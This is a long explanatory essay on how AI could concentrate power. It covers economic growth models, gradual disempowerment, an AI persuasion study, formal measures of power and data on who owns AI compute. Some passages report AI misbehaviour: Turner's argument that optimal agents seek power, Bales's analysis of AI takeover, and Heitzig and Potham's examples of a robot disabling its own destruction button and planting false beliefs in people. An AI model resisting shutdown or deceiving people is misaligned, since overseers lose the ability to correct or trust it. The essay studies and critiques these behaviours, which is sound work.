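Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets its economy grow by 10% a year while every other economy grows by 3%. After about 17 years it produces half of the world's output, and after 50 years about nine-tenths. By then the rest of the world is more than four times as rich as it was, and the leading country has taken nothing from anyone. But foreigners who want the same oil, land or minerals as its companies may be outbid every time.

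Growth rates seldom differ by enough, for long enough, to concentrate power in a few actors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could widen these differences and shorten the time they take to matter. Today, a company can keep buying machines but eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them. For example, a robot that costs $100,000, does work worth $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run would pay for itself within six months, and its earnings could then buy another.

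Growth might then become *super-exponential*, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In that case a country could fall further behind even if it did everything the leader did. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which every economy follows the same curve:

E(t) = e^(t²)

Here E is output and t is the time since the economy began growing along this curve. If the leader is one unit of time ahead of a follower at time t, its output is e^(2t+1) times the follower's, or about 20 times when t is 1 and about 150 times when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, E(t) = e^t, the leader's output would always be about 2.7 times the follower's.

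Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay, examines what could stop the leader. One obstacle is trade. If bigger economies grow faster, countries that trade with one another will grow as one big economy. A country with a quarter of world output that stopped trading with the others would fall behind the other three-quarters. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

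Copying is a bigger obstacle. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. To prevent such copying, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling AI and robots abroad, which would cost them a lot of money. Their AI would also be most useful when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are in other countries. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. If several AI companies were competing for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the profit.

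Suppose the leader in the earlier example grows by 10% a year, and everyone else by 3%, for only ten years. Its share of world output rises from 25% to about 39%. If the others then copy its technology and grow by 10% while it slows to 3%, its share returns to 25% after another ten years. If everyone grows by 10% instead, its share stays at about 39%. The lead therefore widens only while the leader grows faster than the others, and it shrinks if they can copy faster than the leader can invent.

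A commenter on the forum LessWrong said of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that secrets would be easier to keep once AI had replaced the people who knew them. This seems right about leaks and human spies, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

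A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had the world's only advanced AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while everyone else had $400 trillion worth. If its factories and robots could double every month, it would have more than everyone else after nine months. But Forethought estimated that they would take about a year to double once AI could match human workers. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, during which its rivals could catch up or a government could intervene. Forethought later thought faster doubling more plausible, assuming AI would first have greatly improved itself.

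Even a temporary lead could give an actor lasting advantages, and it could gain many of them legally. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such an actor might buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others realised their importance, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or influence regulations in its own favour.

A large share of world output is a resource, and it doesn't guarantee that a country gets what it wants, just as American wealth didn't in Vietnam. A country with nine-tenths of the world's output could outbid anyone, but it might not be able to coerce a small nuclear-armed state.

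### Rights that achieve less

Citizens of a country where AI can do most of the work might live in the richest society in history and have less say in it than their parents had. Suppose 400 people handle claims at an insurance company. If they went on strike today, payments would stop, customers would leave, and the company would probably make them a better offer. Now suppose that in five years AI can do all their work, but the company has promised not to dismiss anyone. They still have their union and their legal right to strike, but if they strike, payments go out as usual and the company has no reason to settle.

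*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen throughout society. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work and thought. This dependence tends to keep them from harming people too badly. As AI replaces people, both influences weaken. A failure in one system can then spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws.

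Governments are the most important case. They have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A state that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them, and would lose less by taking away their rights. AI might also replace its officials and soldiers, who can currently refuse orders.

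A strike gives workers leverage because their employer needs them, whereas an election removes a government because officials, courts and soldiers accept the result. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. If everyone were in that position, elections could in principle still decide who governed. But a government might ignore or cancel an election if it no longer needed the officials, courts and soldiers who now make it leave.

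Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of *rentier states*, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens. These states can depend less on public support and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Many, including Saudi Arabia, have never been democracies.

But some resource-rich countries have stayed democratic. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Botswana is a harder case for the theory, because it found diamonds in 1967, only a year after independence, when its institutions were new. It has held regular elections since, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and gave up power peacefully.

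Norway and Botswana are evidence that income that doesn't come from citizens' work need not by itself end democracy, but neither country tests the whole argument. Norway saves its oil income in a fund and pays for most of its public spending with ordinary taxes. Both countries also still need human teachers, officials, police officers and soldiers, because a government can't use oil money to replace these workers, only to pay them. The two countries are therefore much weaker evidence about a state that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

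Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help with poverty but might not restore people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. A constitutional right to the income would be safer than a benefit that ministers could reduce, but someone would still have to enforce it.

If the claims handlers lose their leverage, their managers may lose theirs too. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems make so many decisions, so quickly, that even company directors and ministers can't control the result. Most people would then lose power without any small group of people gaining it. This would be a different disaster from power being concentrated in a few people, although the two could look alike to someone who had just lost her influence.

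### Wants, beliefs and the ability to organise

People who see their influence shrinking might use what remains to protect themselves, but only if they notice in time and want to act. Dahl studied who wins open disputes, and other theorists added the power to keep an issue off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes argued that theorists had neglected a third dimension of power, the shaping of what people want and believe. If others have shaped someone's beliefs so that she is content with her situation, she will not raise a complaint for anyone to suppress.

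Lukes used research by the political scientist Matthew Crenson on two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago took action against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, did not act until 1962. The company mostly avoided taking a position. People in Gary may have come to accept dirty air as normal, or they may have objected but expected to lose. The difficulty of telling which affects every claim about the third dimension, because contentment may be genuine. Lukes proposed asking what people would want if they could judge for themselves, which is a reasonable question but hard to answer with evidence.

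Researchers can at least measure whether AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The persuaders were AI systems, ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers gave the experts time to prepare and offered £1,000 bonuses for success.

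In the first two experiments, AI shifted people's attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. The championship debaters shifted attitudes by 6.0 points less than AI, and by 4.1 points less after practising against it and studying what it would have said. In a separate experiment, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI.

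AI's advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information it supplied. It replied within a second with messages of about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to human length, its factual claims per conversation fell from around 37 to 12, and it did about as well as the coached debaters. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as much as true ones.

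The fourth experiment found that AI also affected how much money people gave away. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers again questioned 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

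These results don't show how far AI could change a whole society's opinions. The participants had signed up for online studies and typically talked for 14 minutes, while most voters would stop much sooner. In a real campaign, opponents would reply, perhaps with AI of their own. Frequent conversations might make up for the fading of the effects, or people might learn to ignore them. The experiments also didn't test whether AI could make people overlook a loss of power, or accept it. They are good evidence that AI can persuade willing listeners, but only weak evidence that it could exercise anything like Lukes's third dimension of power.

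Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if AI could persuade people on a large scale, the benefits might go to governments, companies and campaigns with the money to use it widely. Suppliers might also benefit, even if everyone had equal access. For example, both sides in a referendum might use the same company's model, and the model might produce much stronger arguments for one side. The company would then have a great deal of influence over the result without owning a newspaper or breaking any electoral law.

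People can also understand what is happening and still be unable to act together. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and prevent them. An employer might do the same. If the insurance company's AI could tell from staff messages who was likely to organise a strike, managers could promote her or move her to another city before she called a meeting. Her colleagues would understand their situation as well as before, but they would have lost the person most likely to bring them together.

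### When AI's gain is people's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales argues that AI can become more powerful without people losing power. He distinguishes power to do things from power over people, and thinks only the second has to come at someone else's expense. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to seek power to do things.

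Bales writes about AI systems that take power for themselves, not about people who direct them. He distinguishes three ways humans could lose. AI might exercise illegitimate power over them (domination), deprive them of what they need to build good lives (incapacitation), or leave humanity with no influence over the course of civilisation (disenfranchisement).

How much people lose depends partly on the AI's goal. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might try to take all the world's resources, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute has little use for them. The loss also depends on whether force works better than trade, since a country can often get another's goods more cheaply by buying them than by going to war.

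An AI system has little reason to control people unless it needs their labour or fears their resistance. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of abilities in which an AI is strong enough to rule people but still has a reason to do so. A more capable AI might leave people alone, or it might take the resources they live on without ruling them. He concludes that the most radical losses would follow only from very strong assumptions, that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled.

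His analysis is less reassuring about people who direct AI. We can only guess whether future AI systems will have unlimited ambitions, but we know that some human rulers have had them. The Goldilocks zone also has a human equivalent, in which a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might have no reason to oppress citizens who could neither help nor threaten him, but would have no selfish reason to look after them either.

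Bales also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans might live well, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, the answer depends on which outcomes are considered, since humans would keep their power over life on Earth but have none over the rest of the galaxy.

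### Competition, access and resistance

Competition between AI companies is a good reason to doubt that one of them will outgrow everyone else, but it wouldn't give the claims handlers their leverage back. If ten companies sell AI that can process claims, the insurer can replace its staff more cheaply than if only one does. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the loss of human influence, because firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't.

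Wide access to AI could also give people power through what they could do for themselves, even if no employer needed them. With good models of their own, the 400 claims handlers might start a rival insurer, although they would still need capital and a licence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents. People would lose some of this power if their AI supplier cut them off.

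Fear of being excluded next might also discourage people from excluding others. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of an economy in which bigger groups grow faster. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 far behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that the fear would be weaker if the group were a single country, because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

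Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also argue, organise and fight back, and they may do so before the danger arrives. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins even a sound bank, the expectation that AI will make people powerless could provoke strikes, new laws or serious conflict. Jedlička thinks AI's future could therefore branch or reverse direction. This is a convincing reason not to extrapolate smoothly from present trends, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

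An effort to keep power widely shared would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people. An insurer's claims handlers, for example, could strike for shares in the company and seats on its board the year before AI could do their jobs, but a year later they would have nothing to bargain with. The shares and seats would still be worth having after the company stopped needing their work, as long as the courts enforced them.

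## Mathematical definitions of power as ability

Suppose the claims handlers win 2% of their insurer's voting shares through bargaining, while two investment funds hold 49% each. A resolution needs more than half of the votes, so neither fund can pass one alone, but either can with the handlers' support. Then one fund buys 2% of the shares from the other. The handlers still own 2%, but the larger fund now has 51% and can pass resolutions without them.

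Voting is the easiest place to measure power as an ability, because the rules state exactly which choices lead to which result.

### Counting decisive votes

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed an index that counts the winning combinations in which each voter is *decisive*, meaning that the resolution would fail without that voter's support.

| Who votes yes | Decisive when A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 | Decisive when they hold 51, 47 and 2 |
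|---|---|---|
| A alone | (resolution fails) | A |
| A and B | A and B | A |
| A and C | A and C | A |
| B and C | B and C | (resolution fails) |
| All three | Nobody | A |

With holdings of 49, 49 and 2, there are six decisive votes and each shareholder casts two of them, so each has one third of the Banzhaf power. With 51, 47 and 2, there are four and A casts them all, so A has all the power. (Dowding, who wants to measure resources relationally, could reply that C's 2% mattered less once the other holdings changed.)

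Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, warn against inferring from the index that A's power has tripled, because the index only shows how voters share power under one set of weights. To compare two sets, they recommend a measure that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose published in 1946, the probability that a voter is decisive if everybody votes by tossing a fair coin. Before the purchase, A decided the result whenever B and C disagreed, which would happen half the time. Afterwards, A always decides it. A's power has therefore doubled, from 1/2 to 1, and C's has fallen from 1/2 to 0.

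Penrose started from how often a voter is on the winning side. If r is that probability, his measure is

ψ = 2r − 1

A voter with no influence still ends up on the winning side half the time, so r is 1/2. Barry called this luck, and the formula removes it, so ψ is 0. With shares of 49, 49 and 2, each shareholder wins in six of the eight possible votes, so r is 3/4 and ψ is 1/2.

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote but no power in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Under the main voting rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had one vote, and the other five members had two or four each. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number.

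The sociologist James Coleman separated two abilities that Penrose's measure combines, the power to prevent a decision and the power to initiate one. Anyone studying the concentration of power needs both, because a voter can have much more of one than the other. Suppose a resolution passes only if all three shareholders vote for it. Whenever it passes, any of them could have stopped it, so each has a power to prevent of 1. But the resolution fails in seven of the eight possible combinations of votes, and a given shareholder could have passed it by changing her own vote in only one of those seven, so her power to initiate is 1/7. Under majority rule, both figures are 1/2.

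Real voters don't toss coins. Felsenthal and Machover call these measures *a priori*, meaning that they describe only the power that comes from the rules, and they compare equal power in this sense to equality before the law. In practice, the handlers decide the outcome only when the two funds disagree, which could happen in every vote or in none.

### Averaging over possible goals

Most actors outside a voting chamber have more than two options and no written set of rules. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents with many kinds of objectives. He says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Money and compute fit this description well, which makes it close to Hobbes's idea of power as present means.

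Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of being able to achieve many goals into a number. They wanted to know whether AI agents would do best by gaining power whatever their goals were, so they needed a measure that didn't depend on any particular goal. In their model, an agent moves between states, and a goal R gives each state a reward. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's power in state s is

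POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over possible goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent didn't choose. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single state.

The simplest case is an agent that can move straight to any of n states and stay there. Suppose the value of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The best of the n values is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected value of the best state is therefore

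∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

An agent has a power of 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, and 9/10 with nine. A second option adds 1/6, but a tenth adds only 1/110.

An agent that can't influence anything still scores 1/2, because it might like the one state it is stuck in. Penrose subtracted this same luck, and his correction would give 2n/(n + 1) − 1 here, or (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is zero for an agent with one option.

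Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their measure depends on the goals it averages over. If every goal rewarded being switched off, a switched-off agent would have the greatest possible power. In response, they proved that in many environments a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of distributing rewards among the states. From this they argued that most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

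According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that such theorems don't show what their authors claim and do little to support worries about an AI catastrophe. Tarsney himself thinks they are valuable but too narrow, because they assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards and also assume a lot about its environment.

### A wider range of outcomes

Tarsney avoids these assumptions by comparing what an actor can bring about in two situations without assigning a number to each. Because actions often have uncertain results, he compares *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes. An actor has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

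In the simplest of his four definitions, *inclusion*, one situation gives an actor more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to sign a contract with a firm that only builds bridges. Her decision tree looks like this:

```
Sign the contract
   ├─ build ............ bridge
   └─ cancel ........... no crossing

Wait
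   ├─ build ............ bridge
   ├─ cancel ........... no crossing
   └─ try a tunnel ..... tunnel (70%) or no crossing (30%)
```

If the mayor signs, she can have a bridge for certain, no crossing for certain, or any mixture of the two by tossing a suitably weighted coin. If she waits, she keeps all these options and can also have a 70% chance of a tunnel. Waiting therefore gives her more power, whatever she wants, because it helps her if she wants a tunnel and makes no difference if she wants a bridge.

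If waiting carried a 10% risk that the bridge firm would go bankrupt, she could no longer guarantee a bridge, so by the inclusion test neither choice would give her more power than the other. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely pass this test, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

Another of his definitions allows more comparisons by letting one swap the names of the outcomes. A mayor who can choose between a bridge and a tunnel then has more power than one who can only have a ferry, although neither can do what the other can. (The other two definitions are stricter versions of these. They require the wider range to extend beyond the narrower one in every direction, as it might if someone gained a lot of money.)

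No definition of this kind can rank every pair of situations and also predict which one an actor with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Tarsney's proof works with as few as three outcomes. Suppose that in one position an actor can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In a second position, she can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. If she would be happy with two of the outcomes, she prefers the first position, where she is certain to get one of them, to the second, where her chance is 4/5. If she would be happy with only one, she prefers the second, where her chance is 3/5 rather than 1/2.

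Power can still be measured with a single number. Tarsney considers taking the highest probability the actor could give each set of outcomes and averaging over all the sets. The average is about 0.69 for the actor who can rule an outcome out and 0.65 for the other. But the second person would be wrong to choose her position by this figure, and an analyst would be wrong to predict her choice from it.

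The problem is smaller for an actor close to *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No one could have a wider range of outcomes to choose from, so almost anyone with a goal has some reason to want absolute power.

### What an actor can guarantee

Tarsney also describes some friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that if any of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. By his definitions, each friend has absolute power over the pizza, so several people can have absolute power at once. But if one friend started to insist on anchovies, the others would lose their absolute power, and only she could still get any pizza she liked.

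A stricter idea from game theory is *effectivity*. An actor is effective for a set of outcomes if it can ensure that one of them happens whatever the others do. None of the friends is effective for a mushroom pizza, because another might object. Since guarantees are rarely perfect, one can also ask how high a probability the actor can secure:

G(X) = max over A's actions a, of the min over others' actions b, of Pr(X, given a and b)

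Here X is a set of outcomes, and G(X) is the highest probability of X that A can guarantee by choosing an action, even if others respond in the way that makes X least likely. If G(X) is 1, A is effective for X.

This is a demanding form of Weber's definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's will "despite resistance". Weber didn't say how much resistance, whereas G assumes the most effective resistance possible. Under the 49, 49 and 2 split, no shareholder alone can guarantee that a resolution passes or that it fails, but any two can guarantee either outcome. The fund with 51% can guarantee either outcome on its own.

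An actor's options can widen while what it can guarantee shrinks. Suppose a law firm employs clerks who can spend next month reviewing contracts or processing claims. The firm then replaces them with a rented AI model, which can do either job or draft patents. Counting only the firm and the model's supplier as players, the results are:

| The firm chooses | The supplier serves it | The supplier cuts it off |
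|---|---|---|
| Before: contracts | Contracts | Contracts |
| Before: claims | Claims | Claims |
| After: contracts | Contracts | No work |
| After: claims | Claims | No work |
| After: patents | Patents | No work |

If the supplier is certain to go on serving the firm, the firm has gained power by Tarsney's inclusion test, since it now has three kinds of work to choose from and can still do the original two. But it could once guarantee that the contracts got done and now it can't, so G(contracts) has fallen from 1 to 0. The supplier has gained the ability to guarantee that the firm does no work, though it can't make the firm draft patents. (The table leaves out the clerks, who could have gone on strike. The firm has escaped that risk by accepting a different one.)

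Effectivity fits the ability-based definition of concentration well. If a few actors can guarantee a major outcome, everyone else together can't block it, because the two groups can't both succeed. Everyone else might still be able to bring about other major outcomes.

But almost no powerful person can guarantee an outcome against all possible resistance. No president could govern if everybody else refused to obey, so an analyst has to say whose resistance counts and how much of it is realistic. Effectivity also leaves out much of what threats achieve. Menge's armed robber can't guarantee that her victim will sign over his house, because he could refuse and be shot. She can guarantee only that he will either sign or die. In practice he will almost certainly sign, so it would be absurd to say that she has no power over whether he does.

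### Measuring human power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for a different purpose. They want to build AI systems whose objective is to preserve and increase people's power, without the systems having to guess what anyone's goals are. A person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the probability that the person would reach one of her possible goals if she had it. Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever she likes of two goals has one bit of power, and someone with eight such goals has three. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. If a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different outcomes, she can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2. The squares add up to 1, so she has no bits at all.

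The probabilities account for human mistakes. Adding options can reduce a person's power if having too many would confuse her, so a system with this objective would stop adding them at some point. The basic form of Turner's measure, by contrast, assumes an agent that always finds the best plan.

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham in effect convert each person's bits back into a number of reliable options, N, and try to keep the sum of all the 1/N low. This discourages leaving anyone with only one option. Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2, or 1. Taking an option from one of them raises her term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options the other person gains.

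That protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one option from the first and giving the others three more each produces 1 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 1.4, which counts as an improvement. In a follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove how the protection depends on a parameter that sets the aversion to inequality. If it were raised from 1 to 2, no gains to three other people, each starting with two options, could make up for reducing one person from two options to one.

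The measure adds up these scores over future moments, with later ones counting for less. The AI favours actions with higher totals but doesn't always take the action with the highest total, in case the measure has missed something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham's model also includes something like a guarantee. It assumes that a person plans for the worst action the AI has not promised to avoid, which gives the AI a reason to make binding promises. But her final score depends on what the AI is likely to do, so an obliging AI can make it high, much as the deferential friends give one another absolute power over the pizza.

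They tested the idea in a tiny simulated world with one robot and one human, who was behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the human wanted to go. Because the world had only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the formula distributes power among people.

Their mathematical examples are more worrying. A robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made them cooperate better. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises their measure of total human power. But the ability to get rid of an AI system is one of the most important powers people could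 have over it, and the formula treats it as one option among many.

### Outcomes, people and evidence

All these measures require someone to decide which outcomes to count. Suppose a dictator lets a citizen paint her front door any of 1,000 colours but decides alone whether the country goes to war. If each colour counts as a separate outcome, she has about ten bits of power over her door and he has one bit over war. If each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, her best option has an expected value of 0.999 and his has 2/3. It would be sensible to give war more weight than paint, but that requires a judgment about what matters in politics, which the formulas don't supply.

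Adding power across people is just as difficult. Under a unanimity rule, three shareholders have a Penrose power of 1/4 each, which adds up to 3/4. But if they agree to vote as a bloc, they control every decision and their joint power is 1. Forming a bloc can also lower the total. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that France, Germany and Belgium had individual powers adding up to 0.8125 under the 1958 rules, but would have had only 0.75 as a bloc. So one can't find the power of a group by adding up its members' power, which is consistent with Arendt's view of power.

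Any total also reflects a view about fairness. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula in which adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, provided nobody else loses any options. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the weakest, but it means the total reflects a concentration of power only when other people lose options. They also say they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power, which is the main thing one would want to know about a ruler with an AI workforce.

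Finally, applying these definitions requires estimating probabilities. A company's articles of association specify the result of every possible vote, but no document specifies what an army would do if the president ordered it to close the parliament, or how quickly a ministry could replace an AI supplier that cut it off. Calculating what a government could guarantee would require a list of everything its opponents might do, including things they haven't thought of yet. Researchers who study real governments and AI companies therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who controls the hardware, who can switch suppliers, and who has managed to stop whom.

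## What can be observed about the distribution of power over and through AI

Researchers have fairly good estimates of who owns AI chips but know much less about what the owners could do with them. Evidence about who can use the strongest models is patchier, and there is very little about who achieves more as a result, which is the kind of evidence closest to power as the capacity to act.

### Who owns the hardware and who uses it

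Because chips differ in speed, *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, states each company's chip holdings in Nvidia H100-equivalents, based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. The four companies other than Meta therefore owned only about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds.

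These ownership figures go out of date quickly. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that the world's stock of AI compute would roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025. If so, the figures predate the purchase of about two-thirds of the hardware that exists in December 2026. The same five companies have probably bought much of it. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

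Most of the leading AI developers are not on the list of big owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
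| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the time, but it rented many of them to cloud customers and used others to choose advertisements and videos. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, may therefore have had less compute than OpenAI, which owned almost none. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. These figures are also becoming outdated. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

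In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and part of another from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), for up to $15 billion a year. Whether this compute is counted as Anthropic's or its competitor's depends on whether one counts by user or by owner. One would have to read the contract to know whether the competitor could cut off Anthropic's access, and how much notice it would have to give.

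Sometimes a developer doesn't control the chips that run its models. For instance, a cloud company may sell access to OpenAI's models from its own servers, and OpenAI may have no right to use those servers for research. How such arrangements are counted could change a developer's estimated compute by around 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### Countries and data centres

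The United States has a larger share of AI hardware than any company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records (27 October 2026) that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share was 78% for the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips, much more than its share of compute, but many of them were slow.

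Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips in China amounted to roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the top of its estimated range is correct, most of China's AI compute was smuggled.

Lists of big data centres cover much less of the hardware than these estimates do. In a July 2026 count of the 60 largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, China had three. But the 60 sites together accounted for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). A country that spread its chips over hundreds of medium-sized buildings would hardly appear on such a list.

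Chinese companies also rent AI compute from data centres outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 this made up about a fifth of their AI compute, and about a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. On 16 November the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute, roughly 760 H100s' worth. Existing providers have ninety days to get a licence.

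The US government doesn't own these data centres and may never have appeared in an inventory of their chips. But if it enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk isn't sure it will, it can take away a large part of the computing power that Chinese developers use for their most ambitious work. The government's power over the data centres depends on their operators wanting more American chips and on officials being willing to withhold them.

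### What a share of hardware tells us

A chip's share of the world's computing capacity depends on what the capacity is used for. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak AI computing capacity in mid-2026, but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents. Agents have to keep long documents and conversations in memory, so they depend more on fast memory and fast connections between chips than on peak speed. The 73% figure is theoretical. When the estimators checked their calculations on a real model, one of the newest chips handled about half as much work as they had calculated.

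A company's share of hardware is a better guide to the size of its AI workforce than to the quality of that workforce's best work. Suppose two companies have the same model, and one has ten times as much compute. It can run roughly ten times as many copies, so it can replace ten times as many clerks. But if both are looking for a single flaw in a power station's software, the company with less compute might find it almost as soon.

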